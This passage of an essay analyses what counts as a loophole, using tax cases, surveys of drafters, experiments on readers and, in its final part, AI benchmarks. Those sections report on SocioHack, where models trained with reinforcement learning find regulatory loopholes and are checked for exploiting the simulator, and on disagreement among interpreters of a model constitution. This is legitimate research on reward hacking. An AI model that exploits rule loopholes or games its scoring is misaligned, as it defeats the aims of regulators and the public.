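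The explanation seems to be that the Court handles the two halves of the third step differently. It treats a provision's purpose as a question of law, which has a correct answer, and an appeal court doesn't have to defer to the trial judge about it. Once the Court has settled the purpose, it considers whether the transaction clearly frustrated that purpose. The government has to convince the Court that it did, but doubt about the purpose itself does little to help the taxpayer. Justice Côté's argument that the company should get the benefit of the doubt was also about whether the transaction frustrated the purpose.

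A court could apply the burden of proof more generously to the taxpayer, refusing the tax saving only if the transaction conflicts with every purpose that a reasonable judge might give the provision. The result in *Deans Knight* would then depend on whether "restrict losses on a change of legal control" is one of those purposes.

In *Lipson v. Minister of National Revenue* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada said that some uncertainty is inherent whenever a court applies law to unique facts, and that wanting to avoid it does not justify ignoring the rule.

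A burden of proof determines who wins when the court is unsure. It doesn't make an unsettled purpose definite, and a taxpayer who wins because the court was unsure may still have used a loophole.

### The 2024 amendments

Parliament amended the general rule in 2024, and most of the changes apply to transactions from the start of that year. A transaction can now count as avoidance if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes, where previously it had to be the primary one. Parliament also added a penalty of up to a quarter of the tax benefit, with exceptions that include people who disclose the transaction.

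The change most relevant to purpose is that a court must now treat a significant lack of economic substance as an important sign of abuse. A transaction may lack substance because, for example, it leaves the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss unchanged. Canada Trustco's nearly riskless purchase might have been harder to defend under this rule. But the lack of substance is only a sign. Someone who moves savings into a tax-free account hardly changes their economic position, and Parliament created such accounts for people to use. A court still has to name the statute's purpose to distinguish such a transfer from abuse.

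In its 2023 budget, the government also said the general rule should apply whether or not anyone had foreseen the strategy, which is an answer to the argument from *Alta Energy*.

According to EY, Parliament added a specific provision to stop the kind of planning used in *Deans Knight*. The majority declined to consider it because it came after the deal. That seems right, since a later amendment is ambiguous evidence. Parliament may have been repairing a rule that had fallen short of its purpose, or it may have decided to prohibit something it had been content to allow.

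### An older American case

American judges had read a purpose into tax law long before any legislature told them to. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. She wanted to sell those shares, but she would have owed tax on a dividend if her company had paid them out to her directly. The law exempted shares received in a corporate reorganisation, which it defined to include a transfer of assets to a new company under the same owner. So she set up a new company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it within a week. She then took the shares, sold them and reported a capital gain, which was taxed less than a dividend.

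The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for her, reasoning that a statute drafted in such detail should be read literally. The appeal court and the Supreme Court ruled against her. Justice Sutherland asked whether what she had done, apart from her tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". He concluded that it wasn't, because the company she had used did no business and she hadn't used it to reorganise one.

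To reach this result, the Court had to decide only that Congress meant the provision for changes to real businesses, not why Congress favoured reorganisations or whether the policy was wise. Many textualists could reach the same result by saying that creating a company for six days was not a "reorganisation" in the ordinary sense. On that reading, *Gregory* may not involve a loophole, because the taxpayer failed to satisfy the text. The Canadian rule avoids this ambiguity because courts need it only when the taxpayer has satisfied the text.

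### Asking about the taxpayer instead

Legislatures can try to avoid naming a statute's purpose by writing a test about the taxpayer instead. American courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress added a version to the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it apart from those effects.

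Under a similar rule for subsidies, the paper split (B) would fail easily, because it changes nothing about the firm except the payment and the owner has no other reason for it. A court would not have to choose among fixed costs, wider ownership and the bare bargain as the statute's purpose. But B would fail even if the legislature had agreed on nothing beyond the number 50, and the owner would then lose without having defeated any purpose.

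The test can also catch people who are doing what the legislature hoped they would. Congress gives tax credits to investors in low-income housing because few people would otherwise invest in it. An investor may expect to lose money apart from the credit. When Congress enacted the section, the staff of its Joint Committee on Taxation explained that courts should not use it to deny tax benefits consistent with Congress's purpose in granting them, and gave this credit as an example.

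Such an exception fits most naturally in the phrase about when the doctrine is relevant. Under section 7701(o), courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never enacted the section, and they disagree about what this requires. *Liberty Global v. United States* (2023) concerned a company that had used a gap in the 2017 tax reform to avoid tax on a very large gain. The company argued that the doctrine wasn't relevant to its transactions. A federal district court in Colorado held that relevance is not a separate question, because the doctrine is relevant whenever a transaction fails the two-part test. The company appealed. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), a dispute about payments to small affiliated insurance companies, the US Tax Court held that judges must decide relevance separately. It then found the doctrine relevant and ruled against the taxpayers.

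If the Tax Court is right, a judge who wants to protect the housing credit probably has to consider legislative purpose again, because she needs some idea of what the credit is for. If the district court is right, she can skip that inquiry, but she must then protect the credit some other way or rely on the tax authorities not to challenge it.

Australia's rule, Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, gives even more weight to the taxpayer's purpose. The tax authorities can cancel a tax benefit if someone entered into or carried out a scheme for the dominant purpose of obtaining it. Courts infer that purpose from eight listed matters rather than from anyone's actual state of mind. These matters include how and when people carried out the scheme and how it changed their finances.

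In *Commissioner of Taxation v. Hart* (2004), a couple borrowed money partly for a new home and partly for a house they rented out. They could deduct interest only on the second part. Their lender let them direct every repayment to the first part, which increased the debt on the rented house and therefore their deductions. The High Court of Australia held that Part IVA applied. The court had to decide why a borrower would arrange a loan this way, which is much easier than deciding what the interest deduction is for.

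Part IVA has its own exclusion, with some exceptions, for benefits that come from a choice the Act expressly provides. Applying this exclusion is more mechanical than inquiring into purpose, but the legislature still had to decide which choices to offer.

The Canadian rule combines the two approaches. Its second step concerns the taxpayer's purpose, and its third concerns the statute's. *Canada Trustco* explains why the second step isn't enough. A person may put money into a registered retirement savings plan with no business purpose, but Parliament wants people to use these plans. Buell's proposal to identify evaders by their state of mind also needs a test of the statute's purpose, because someone who wants only a benefit may still be doing what the legislature wanted.

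### Easy cases and hard ones

The four statements of one purpose in *Deans Knight* don't show that judges would differ as much about an ordinary provision, because the disputes that reach a final court are disproportionately those in which both sides thought they could win. Most people who have to decide what a tax provision is for never go to court. An adviser may tell a client to drop a plan that defeats an obvious purpose, and the tax authorities have little reason to object to a plan that the purpose plainly allows.

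Agreement among judges is also hard to interpret. The judges who heard these cases had similar training, read the same earlier decisions and, on appeal, discussed the case before they ruled. The Federal Court of Appeal began with the trial judge's version of the purpose and changed a word. Judges who reach the same purpose may have found something that was already there, or they may have learned to construct purposes in the same way. Their written reasons don't show which happened, because a judge who constructs a purpose will still describe it as Parliament's. Gordon's 1963 speech is better evidence than any of the judgments that the purpose in *Deans Knight* existed before the judges named it.

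## What surveys of drafters and experiments on readers show

Judges infer a statute's purpose from documents, often decades after the people who wrote them have left. Two law professors instead surveyed the staff who draft statutes for the US Congress, and several groups of psychologists and philosophers have asked laypeople and lawyers what rules are for and when somebody has broken one. Drafters might know whether a law had a purpose before any judge named one, because they were there when Congress made it. The answers from laypeople and lawyers can show whether people who read the same rule see the same purpose in it.

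### Inside the drafting process

In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 137 congressional staffers from both parties, both chambers and several committees 171 questions. The questions covered what the staffers knew about the rules courts use to read statutes, what they thought of committee reports, and when they meant to leave decisions to government agencies. Victoria Nourse and Jane Schacter had published a smaller study based on interviews with Senate staff in 2002.

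According to the staff, members often strike a deal before anybody writes statutory language. Their policy staff reduce the deal to bullet points or a rough outline and send it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers write the text. The policy staff, who answer to the members, write the committee report themselves. Members and their advisers are much more likely to learn what a bill does from such reports than from the bill. Of the staff surveyed, 92 per cent thought legislative history useful to courts that want to know what Congress intended, and the staff valued it above any other aid. Some of them presumably write committee reports, though, which may have made them more favourable to legislative history.

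Suppose the committee report on the small-firm subsidy explains that the money will help firms too small to bear fixed costs (P1). A lawyer in the Legislative Counsel's office, working from the bullet points, adds a sentence to the bill that counts each company as a separate employer. Most members of Congress read the report but never see that sentence. When the owner of the 120-worker firm splits it on paper (B), he uses words that nobody negotiated to defeat an aim that the members had read about before they voted.

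The survey makes both this account and the textualists' account plausible. When Gluck and Bressman asked why statutes contain ambiguities, 99 per cent of the staff cited the need for consensus, 93 per cent the complexity of the issue, 92 per cent a lack of time and 91 per cent a wish to leave the decision to somebody else. Compromise and haste are evidently both common, so a judge who wants to know which produced a particular clause has to look at the history of that clause.

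Bressman and Gluck published the second half of their results in 2014. The staff had repeatedly told them that personnel, committee structure and procedure influence the details of a statute more than the courts' rules of interpretation do. Shepsle had called Congress a "they," not an "it," and Bressman and Gluck say the same of statutes in one of their headings. A large bill may combine sections from several committees, each with its own knowledge and drafting habits.

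The Supreme Court overlooked this in *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey*, which, like *Arlington*, was about whether "attorney's fees" include experts' fees. The Court held that they don't, because many other statutes mention both kinds of fees. But 37 of the 41 statutes it used for comparison came from committees other than the one that produced the statute in dispute, so the difference in wording was poor evidence of a difference in aim.

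If a statute has many authors working separately, its parts may have purposes even when the whole doesn't. The Supreme Court of Canada looks for the purpose of the provisions in dispute rather than one overriding aim for the entire Income Tax Act, and that approach suits such statutes better.

### Manning's reply

Manning accepts the survey's findings for the sake of argument but says they resolve little of the uncertainty. If the staff never thought about the difference between attorney's fees and experts' fees, then Congress probably decided nothing about experts, and learning more about how the staff work won't reveal a decision. A court still has to adopt some rule for such cases. Manning would let courts go on presuming that different words mean different things, even when the drafters didn't have that presumption in mind, because it gives Congress an easy way to draw distinctions when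 it wants to.

Manning also asks whether the deal is contained in the bullet points, the committee report or the enacted text. Gluck and Bressman think their results count against the text, because lawyers who don't answer to any member wrote it after the members had agreed. Manning replies that the text is what Congress chose to vote on. Congress could attach committee reports to its bills or incorporate them by reference, but it usually doesn't. He concludes that surveys can't settle which document to use, because the choice depends on what ought to count as an act of Congress.

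This argument is persuasive about legal authority but less so about purpose, because Manning is mainly concerned with whether Congress decided the precise issue before a court. Congress will seldom have decided whether a firm split only on paper qualifies for a subsidy. But the split can still defeat the legislators' aim, even if they never imagined it. If members read in a report that the subsidy was for firms that can't afford an accountant, and voted for it on that basis, they had that aim whether or not the report binds the courts.

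Manning could answer, as Dworkin did, that someone still has to decide whose aims count as the legislature's and how to combine them. As when a statute has several admissible purposes, those decisions matter only if the aims lead to different judgments of the manoeuvre.

A more basic limitation of the survey is that Gluck and Bressman asked about drafting in general. From their results, a judge can learn that a committee report is a sensible place to look for a statute's aim, but not what she will find there, or whether she will find anything. For that she needs a statement about the particular law. *Legislative Intent and Agency* gives an Australian example. The High Court had found too little evidence that a code of procedure in the Migration Act excluded the common law's rules of natural justice. Parliament then amended the Act, and the minister said explicitly in Parliament that the amendment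 was meant to make the code exhaustive.

### How readers attribute purposes

de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues (2022), in *Purposes in Law and in Life*, argue that judges have some reason to attribute purposes to laws in the way ordinary people do, because a law can't guide people who misunderstand it. They don't claim that this reason is decisive. A judge who thinks the elected legislature should prevail could look for its original intention even if nobody else thought about purpose that way.

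They ran four experiments to find out what ordinary people do. In the first two, participants read stories in which somebody creates a rule for one end and later uses it for another. In one story, Lord Bacon discovers wartime land mines on his estate and introduces a fine for trespassing to protect the poor families who walk across it. Over the years he comes to despise the poor, and he tells friends that he no longer cares about the mines and only wants to keep everyone but nobles off his land. Other versions put the bad aim first, and the first experiment also included versions about physical objects, such as a wall round the estate. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each aim was the purpose.

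The other two experiments were about disagreement among lawmakers, not change over time. In one story, all 50 members of a city council vote to clear houses from the city's hillsides. Thirty of them want to raise the value of land downtown, and 20 want to protect the people in the hillside slums from landslides. In another version, the majority has the better motive. The law achieves both aims to some extent. Participants learn that courts are asking about the law's purpose, which may determine whether somebody is legally liable.

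The p-values in the table give the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if moral value had no effect.

| Participants | Conflict in the story | Purpose they favoured | Did moral value matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 145 American laypeople | Original aim or present use | Present use | No effect detected (p = .83) |
| 150 Brazilian lawyers and law students | Original aim or present use | Present use | No effect detected (p = .68) |
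| 145 American laypeople | Majority's aim or minority's | Majority's | No effect detected (p = .30) |
| 101 Brazilian lawyers | Majority's aim or minority's | Majority's | Yes, they favoured good aims (p < .01) |

The preference for present use is surprising because legal theorists have written far more about legislators' intentions and the best justification for a law. Participants in the first experiment treated rules and walls almost identically, so the preference isn't limited to law.

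But Lord Bacon both made the rule and changed his mind about it, so the result may mean that people look to what a rule is used for now or to what its author wants now. With a statute these can differ, because the members who passed it leave the legislature and other people apply it. Earlier experiments on objects suggest that it matters who changes the use. When an inventor made a device for catching bugs and a later owner used it to collect raindrops, people said it was still for catching bugs. When a whole community decided to use metal drinking straws only as wind chimes, people said the straws' purpose had changed.

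If the people subject to a law could change its purpose by the way they use it, a loophole would stop being one once enough of them had exploited it. For example, paper splits that defeated the subsidy's purpose in the first year would fulfil it by the tenth. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking gives a similar result if the base policy includes the splits. De Almeida and colleagues leave open whether anyone other than a rule's author can change its purpose, so their findings don't show that ordinary people's views lead to this conclusion.

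The stories about the city council are closer to real legislation. The laypeople gave the majority's aim higher ratings, but on average they also agreed that the minority's aim was the law's purpose. They evidently accepted that a law can have two purposes, whereas many lawyers who argue over "the" purpose of a statute assume that it has only one.

Laypeople were also as ready to attribute a bad purpose to a law as a good one, which fits the earlier example of the shopkeeper who evades a law against her religion. This is evidence that Hart and Sacks's assumption of reasonable legislators and Dworkin's search for the best justification don't describe how most people think about purpose, though neither was meant to.

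The lawyers in the last experiment gave answers closer to Dworkin's view. They tended to accept the aim of a minority of the council as a purpose of the law if the aim was good and to reject it if it was bad. The paper suggests that lawyers may use a special concept of purpose when somebody's liability depends on the answer. But the lawyers were Brazilian and the laypeople American, so the difference may come from culture rather than training, as the paper acknowledges. Finding an effect in only one group is also weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the groups directly.

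Newer work gives another reason for caution about the laypeople's answers. *From artifacts to human lives* (Prinzing, Rose and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies, with 13,720 observations in all, of how people judge purposes in several domains. Morality, effectiveness, original design and present practice each affected people's judgments in every domain tested, so there may well be an effect of morality too small to show up among 145 people. How much original design and present practice mattered depended on who designs a thing and who uses it, which supports the suspicion that Lord Bacon's authorship influenced the answers about his rule.

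### When the text and the purpose conflict

In other experiments, participants judge whether somebody has broken a rule whose purpose is already known. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) reports four such studies with volunteers, mostly Brazilian, recruited through social media. In the first, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one runs about, jumps and barks. The owner wants to spare customers a nuisance. Participants judged whether each of several visitors broke the rule, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the visitor was a dog and whether it bothered other customers.

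| Visitor | Said it broke the rule | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Stuffed dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Both the text and the purpose influenced the answers, but the text mattered more. Most people thought a quiet dog that hardly bothered anyone broke the rule, but most did not think a robot dog did, even though it bothered people almost as much as the misbehaved dog.

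Participants thought the guide dog was as clearly a dog as the quiet dog, and no more of a nuisance, but only about half as many said it broke the rule. Neither the ban's wording nor the aim they had read can explain this difference. They probably added their own aim, that blind people should be able to eat in restaurants. Similarly, anyone who calls the paper split a loophole may be adding the aim that the state shouldn't pay for nothing.

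The second study, with 200 people, used four rules, including a ban on vehicles in a park and a ban on shoes in a house, and varied separately whether an action broke a rule's text and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. For example, wearing new, clean shoes in the house breaks only the text of the shoe ban, while walking in with muddy bare feet defeats only its purpose. The estimated probability that a participant would call an action a violation was 0.62 if it broke only the text and 0.22 if it defeated only the purpose.

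The second figure doesn't show how many people recognised the muddy bare feet as a kind of loophole. Participants had to say whether somebody *broke the rule*, and people who call something a loophole usually think it doesn't break the rule. A participant who answered no may have thought that the visitor had done nothing wrong or that she had exploited a loophole, and the study can't distinguish the two.

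A question about blame comes closer to what people mean when they complain of a loophole. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) tested whether violating the spirit of a law makes someone culpable beyond any breach of its letter, and found that people can be blamed even when they haven't broken the letter. The taxpayer who complains about the owner splitting his firm may concede that he is entitled to the money and still blame him for splitting it.

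Struchiner and colleagues examined blame in their remaining studies. The third study used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message to his phone although the law forbids sending texts while driving. Separate groups, 175 people in all, judged whether the driver had done what the law's words described, whether he deserved blame, or whether he had broken the law. Across the cases, judgments that somebody broke the rule correlated about equally with judgments about the text (0.55) and about blame (0.61). Blame could have played a larger role because the cases were unclear, or because each person was asked only one question.

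The fourth study therefore returned to clear cases, with 364 people. Some judged only whether the person had broken the rule, while others also judged whether he was to blame, whether he had violated the rule's wording, or both. Average agreement that he had broken the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

| | Broke only the text | Defeated only the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
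| With a question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

People read rules more literally when they could also express a view about blame. Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. People's concept of a rule may include both its text and its moral aim, and a separate question about blame may lead them to set the moral aim aside. Or the concept may be purely textual, but people dislike saying that a blameless person broke a rule unless they can excuse him in another way.

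The last column, which is more relevant to loopholes, hardly changes. People placed a manoeuvre that satisfied the text but defeated the purpose slightly below the middle of the scale, whether or not they were asked about blame. The experiment mainly shows that people vary in how strictly they treat harmless breaches. It also used blame as a substitute for purpose, and the two can differ. For example, an ambulance that drives through the park deserves no blame but makes the park less safe.

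*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022) found the preference for text across 15 countries, not just in Brazil, in studies with 5,794 participants altogether. Its strength varied by country because people's moral views of an act influenced their verdicts to different degrees. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral views and follow the text. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) found that moral appraisals pulled people away from the literal reading, more under time pressure and less after reflection.

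These textualist experts and the Brazilian lawyers who favoured good purposes answered different questions, so their answers need not conflict. A lawyer can believe that a law has a respectable purpose and still hold that only its words determine who has broken it. Scalia and Garner come close to that position, since they let purpose settle the meaning of ambiguous words but not override clear ones.

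### What agreement among readers is evidence of

Hannikainen and colleagues also had pairs of people play a game that gave them an incentive to reach the same verdict without communicating. The incentive made players keep closer to the literal meaning of rules. Two people who expect to disagree about what is fair can still both recognize the literal meaning, so it is the easiest thing for them to agree on. People may therefore agree about a rule because each is trying to match the others, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence about the person who wrote it.

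Suppose 95 readers out of 100 say that the paper split defeats the subsidy's purpose. Their answers would show that those readers rank B below A, but not that anybody in the legislature did. All 95 may just dislike paying people to fill in forms, and they might say the same about any subsidy, including one that the legislature had agreed on as a bare bargain (P3).

An experiment could test this by keeping the text fixed and varying what readers are told about the legislature. Half would learn that one party had bargained for the rule that each company counts separately, and half that a clerk had copied it from a register. If the first group were much less inclined to call B a loophole, the readers would be judging it by what the legislature did. If both groups gave the same answers, they would be judging it by their own idea of a good subsidy.

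When de Almeida and colleagues varied how many city councillors held an aim, both laypeople and lawyers changed their answers, so both treat purpose as depending at least partly on what lawmakers wanted. This counts against the view that talk of purpose only ever expresses the speaker's values. But the participants knew every councillor's motive because the story stated it, and readers of a real statute have far less information.

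The lawyers' answers also changed when the experiments varied the moral quality of an aim but kept the number of councillors who held it the same. Differences in council support can't explain this change, so it is the best experimental evidence that lawyers partly construct the purposes they attribute. The majority's wishes also influenced the same lawyers, so the evidence doesn't show that they construct purposes entirely.

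Sympathy can influence judges as well. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie found in 2015 that judges were more likely to discharge a credit-card debt if the debtor had spent the money on caring for a sick relative than on a spring-break trip. The judges may have seen the same purpose in the bankruptcy law in both cases. But a judge who wanted to help the first debtor could easily have written that the law was meant to relieve people like him.

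If nearly all readers rank splitting the firm on paper below leaving it alone, the owner can still predict that ranking before he acts, just as he could predict the ranking of Doerfler's imagined author. But being predictable doesn't make it the legislature's ranking, and neither would agreement among annotators or AI models.

It is also unclear how often readers would agree if they had to supply the purpose themselves. Struchiner and colleagues told their participants why the restaurant had banned dogs, and de Almeida and colleagues told theirs what each group of councillors wanted. To test this with the subsidy, an experiment would have to show people only the provision, with its threshold of 50 workers and its rule about separate companies, and ask them what it was for before telling them about the owner and his three plants.

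## How tests on AI models decide what counts as a loophole

Researchers who want to count the loopholes an AI model finds in real regulations need a standard that a program can apply to thousands of plans. An experimenter can tell people what a restaurant's dog ban is for, but these researchers rarely have an agreed statement of each regulation's purpose. They have used three substitutes: a later amendment that closed a loophole, a flaw they planted themselves, and agreement among several readers.

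### Scoring plans against an answer key

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments that each combine a body of rules with points for certain outcomes. The 32 historical environments are based on real rules with documented loopholes that were later closed, including US rules on insider trading and drug patents. A few of these rules are private, such as an airline's ticket conditions and the National Basketball Association's salary cap. The researchers call the amendments that closed the loopholes "patches". They removed the patches from the rules and kept them as an answer key.

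For the 20 synthetic environments, a language model wrote new regulations with a planted flaw, and people checked them. The 20 fictional environments use the same regulations but are set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

A model then goes through rounds of reinforcement learning:

1. It receives the rules, the points on offer and a list of patches, and writes six plans in ordinary prose.
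2. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, acts as a simulator. It works out which actions each plan involves, what would follow and how many points the plan earns.
3. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. The others get more the higher they rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Successful exploits become new patches, which go on the list for the next round.

Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes. The researchers define a loophole as a plan that complies with the current patches while exploiting "underspecified or unintended aspects of the rule system". A plan counts if Gemini-3-flash, now acting as a judge, decides that it exploits the vulnerability that a patch in the answer key closes. The scoring doesn't involve identifying a purpose behind the rules, although the word "unintended" refers to one.

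On the historical set, the discoveries matched 61.25 per cent of the patches (the recall), and 90.85 per cent of the discoveries matched some patch (the precision). The table compares the recall with that of three methods that were also allowed 60 plans per environment but did not train the model.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write all the plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
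| Prompt repeatedly with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combine and alter the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The model found over half of the historical patches without any training, perhaps because it had read about the loopholes. Memory can't be the whole explanation, since the model also found many of the planted flaws in invented worlds. Reinforcement learning had the best recall only on the historical set. The researchers attribute this to each planted environment concentrating on one flaw, which leaves little to find after the first success.

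Two people labelled 100 pairs of plans and patches to check the judge, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 83 pairs. The judge's labels matched the final labels on 93, which gives a κ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

These people had a narrower task than identifying loopholes. Their instructions defined a patch as an amendment that closes a loophole, and they judged only whether the plan exploited that loophole. Their agreement shows that people can recognise the same mechanism in two descriptions, but it doesn't show that they think using the mechanism defeats the regulation's purpose.

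In 3 of the judge's 50 matches, the annotators found that the plan did what the patch required. One of these plans removed pre-ticked consent boxes, which the patch banned. Obeying a reform and evading it involve the same mechanism, so a judge that looks for shared mechanisms can confuse them.

A plan might also score well by exploiting quirks in how the simulator scores plans rather than the regulation itself. To test for this, the researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. This is some evidence that the model was not exploiting the simulator, but not proof, because training can teach a model to write high-scoring plans without teaching it to recognise them.

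When the model reviewed the loopholes it had discovered, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative. Liu, Mou and colleagues count the rest as misses, which assumes that the answer key is right. The low rate could instead mean that nothing is wrong with most of the plans. But the model's judgements of its own plans are weak evidence about purpose either way, because it seems to respond mainly to wording. It often refused a blunt request to hack a system but almost never refused to maximise points, and it refused more often in the synthetic environments than in fictional ones with the same flaws.

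The researchers present their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not claim to measure economic damage. They acknowledge that the simulator simplifies real institutions, that the judge may miss fine legal distinctions, and that they trained only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### What a later patch is evidence of

Suppose the legislature amends the small-firm subsidy so that companies under one owner count as a single employer. In a test that uses this amendment as its answer key, splitting the firm on paper (B) would count as a loophole. But the amendment, like the one that followed *Deans Knight*, could be either a repair of the original statute or a change of policy. It shows that the later legislature prefers keeping the firm whole (A) to B, but gives no reason to attribute that ranking to the earlier statute.

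Some amendments would lead to plainly wrong answers. If the legislature lowered the threshold from 50 workers to 30 to save money, an ordinary firm of 40 workers would lose its subsidy, but nobody would say it had been using a loophole. Liu, Mou and colleagues avoid most such cases by starting from loopholes already described in news reports, forums and policy documents. This makes their answer key more credible, but it relies on judgements about purpose that journalists and forum users had already made.

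The NBA's salary cap is a harder case because it is part of an agreement between team owners and players, so a change to it may be a new bargain rather than a fix for a loophole.

The matching judge also needs some idea of purpose, because it is instructed to identify what each patch "is designed to fix". A plan can comply with a patch's wording while defeating its purpose. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, some later plans complied with the wording of patches written during training but kept the mechanism those patches were meant to block.

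The answer key leaves out loopholes that nobody closed. A legislature may leave one open because it hasn't noticed it, because the people who benefit lobby to keep it, or because closing it would hurt others. Of the distinct discoveries on the historical set, 12.8 per cent matched no patch. The researchers call this share the "novel true positive rate", but an unmatched plan could be a new loophole, a sensible business decision or a mistake.

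They say such plans need further checks, and had Gemini-3-flash rate each plan for specificity, feasibility and severity. The first two ratings don't distinguish a loophole from ordinary planning. The severity rating comes closer because it is partly based on whether a plan distorts the regulation's purpose, but Gemini has to decide for itself what that purpose is.

### Three stages of drug-patent reform

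One historical environment simulates the Hatch–Waxman Act, a 1984 US statute on generic drugs. Under the Act, a company with a patent on a drug can delay approval of a generic version for up to 30 months by suing the competitor. Liu, Mou and colleagues compared the order of the patches written during training with the order of real reforms.

The first patch, like a law Congress passed in 2003, stopped companies from obtaining several of these delays in succession. The next patches restricted settlements in which the patent holder pays the generic company to stay off the market. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that such settlements can be challenged under antitrust law. Later patches limited the number of patent suits per drug and restricted product hopping, in which a company moves patients to a slightly different version of a drug before the generic arrives. Members of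 Congress had proposed similar limits in bills that, according to the researchers, had not become law as of 2026.

The researchers say this match in order is a tendency and isn't guaranteed. It may also be partly due to memorization, since the model's training text almost certainly included discussion of the 2003 and 2013 reforms.

The 2003 amendment is the best evidence of a loophole in the Hatch–Waxman Act, though a different Congress passed it 19 years after the Act. *Actavis* is weaker evidence because the Court was applying antitrust law, and a settlement that breaks that law is illegal even if the Act did not prohibit it.

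No authority has closed off the practices in the last group. The bills show that their sponsors object, but not that Congress does, and certainly not that the Congress of 1984 would have. Their failure to pass isn't evidence that Congress approves, either, because most bills fail, often for lack of time.

Whether these practices are loopholes therefore depends on what the Act was for. Lawyers usually describe it as a compromise between getting cheap generics to patients sooner and preserving the reward for inventing drugs. A new version that works better serves the second aim even if it delays a generic, so we need to know how much delay the compromise allowed. A trivial change made only to keep out a competitor serves neither aim and looks like a loophole, unless Congress knowingly left companies free to make such changes. The last group probably contains both loopholes and practices that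 the compromise allowed, and we can't tell which are which just because a bill exists.

### Flaws that researchers plant

The designers of a synthetic environment choose its flaw, so there is no doubt about what the flaw is. The regulation's purpose is therefore as definite as the true reward in a toy environment.

Liu, Mou and colleagues used a list of ten types of flaw. One type, the eligibility exploit, covers rules that allocate resources by label. Their examples include a startup that registers shell companies to claim a tax incentive several times. The paper split is almost the same manoeuvre. It would count as a loophole on this list without anyone considering the subsidy's purpose, although under the bare bargain (P3) it defeats no purpose.

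Planted flaws help measure how well a model searches, but they can't show that real statutes have purposes, because a real legislature may have wanted the feature a designer would call a flaw. Even in these environments, the designers' intentions cover only part of what a model might do. About a third of the distinct discoveries matched no planted flaw (34.2 per cent in the synthetic set and 32.6 per cent in the fictional one), so the answer key can't be used to judge them.

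### Measuring disagreement instead

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures, without an answer key, how often different interpreters disagree about whether somebody has complied with a rule. The researchers asked five open-weight models whether AI responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic had published for its model Claude.

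Their measure is Shannon entropy. If a share p of the interpreters answers yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 if all five agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one about seeking only humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85 per cent. A conversation counts even if only one of the five models dissented, so these figures don't mean that the models were usually evenly split.

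He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell every model to use the same method of interpretation, chosen from 12 based largely on Scalia and Garner's canons. The 12 methods included a narrow reading, modelled on textualism, and a broad one, modelled on purposivism. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no such instruction. But the effect varied by rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 methods removed more disagreement than it created.

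The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged responses under each of the 12 methods to see which wording produced the least disagreement. One rewrite changed a requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty into a requirement not to "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had largely survived. But the new rule requires less, which probably explains some of the extra agreement. A soup recipe, for example, does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the old rule but clearly satisfies the new one.

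Another rewrite went much further, turning a rule that a response must minimise long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include at least one original song or rhyme that teaches good behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. Agreement was the proxy reward here, and the rewriting model increased it but lost the rule's aim. The annotators rejected this method's rewrites because they could compare them with the originals. He and colleagues accept that reducing disagreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still reflects what its maker intended.

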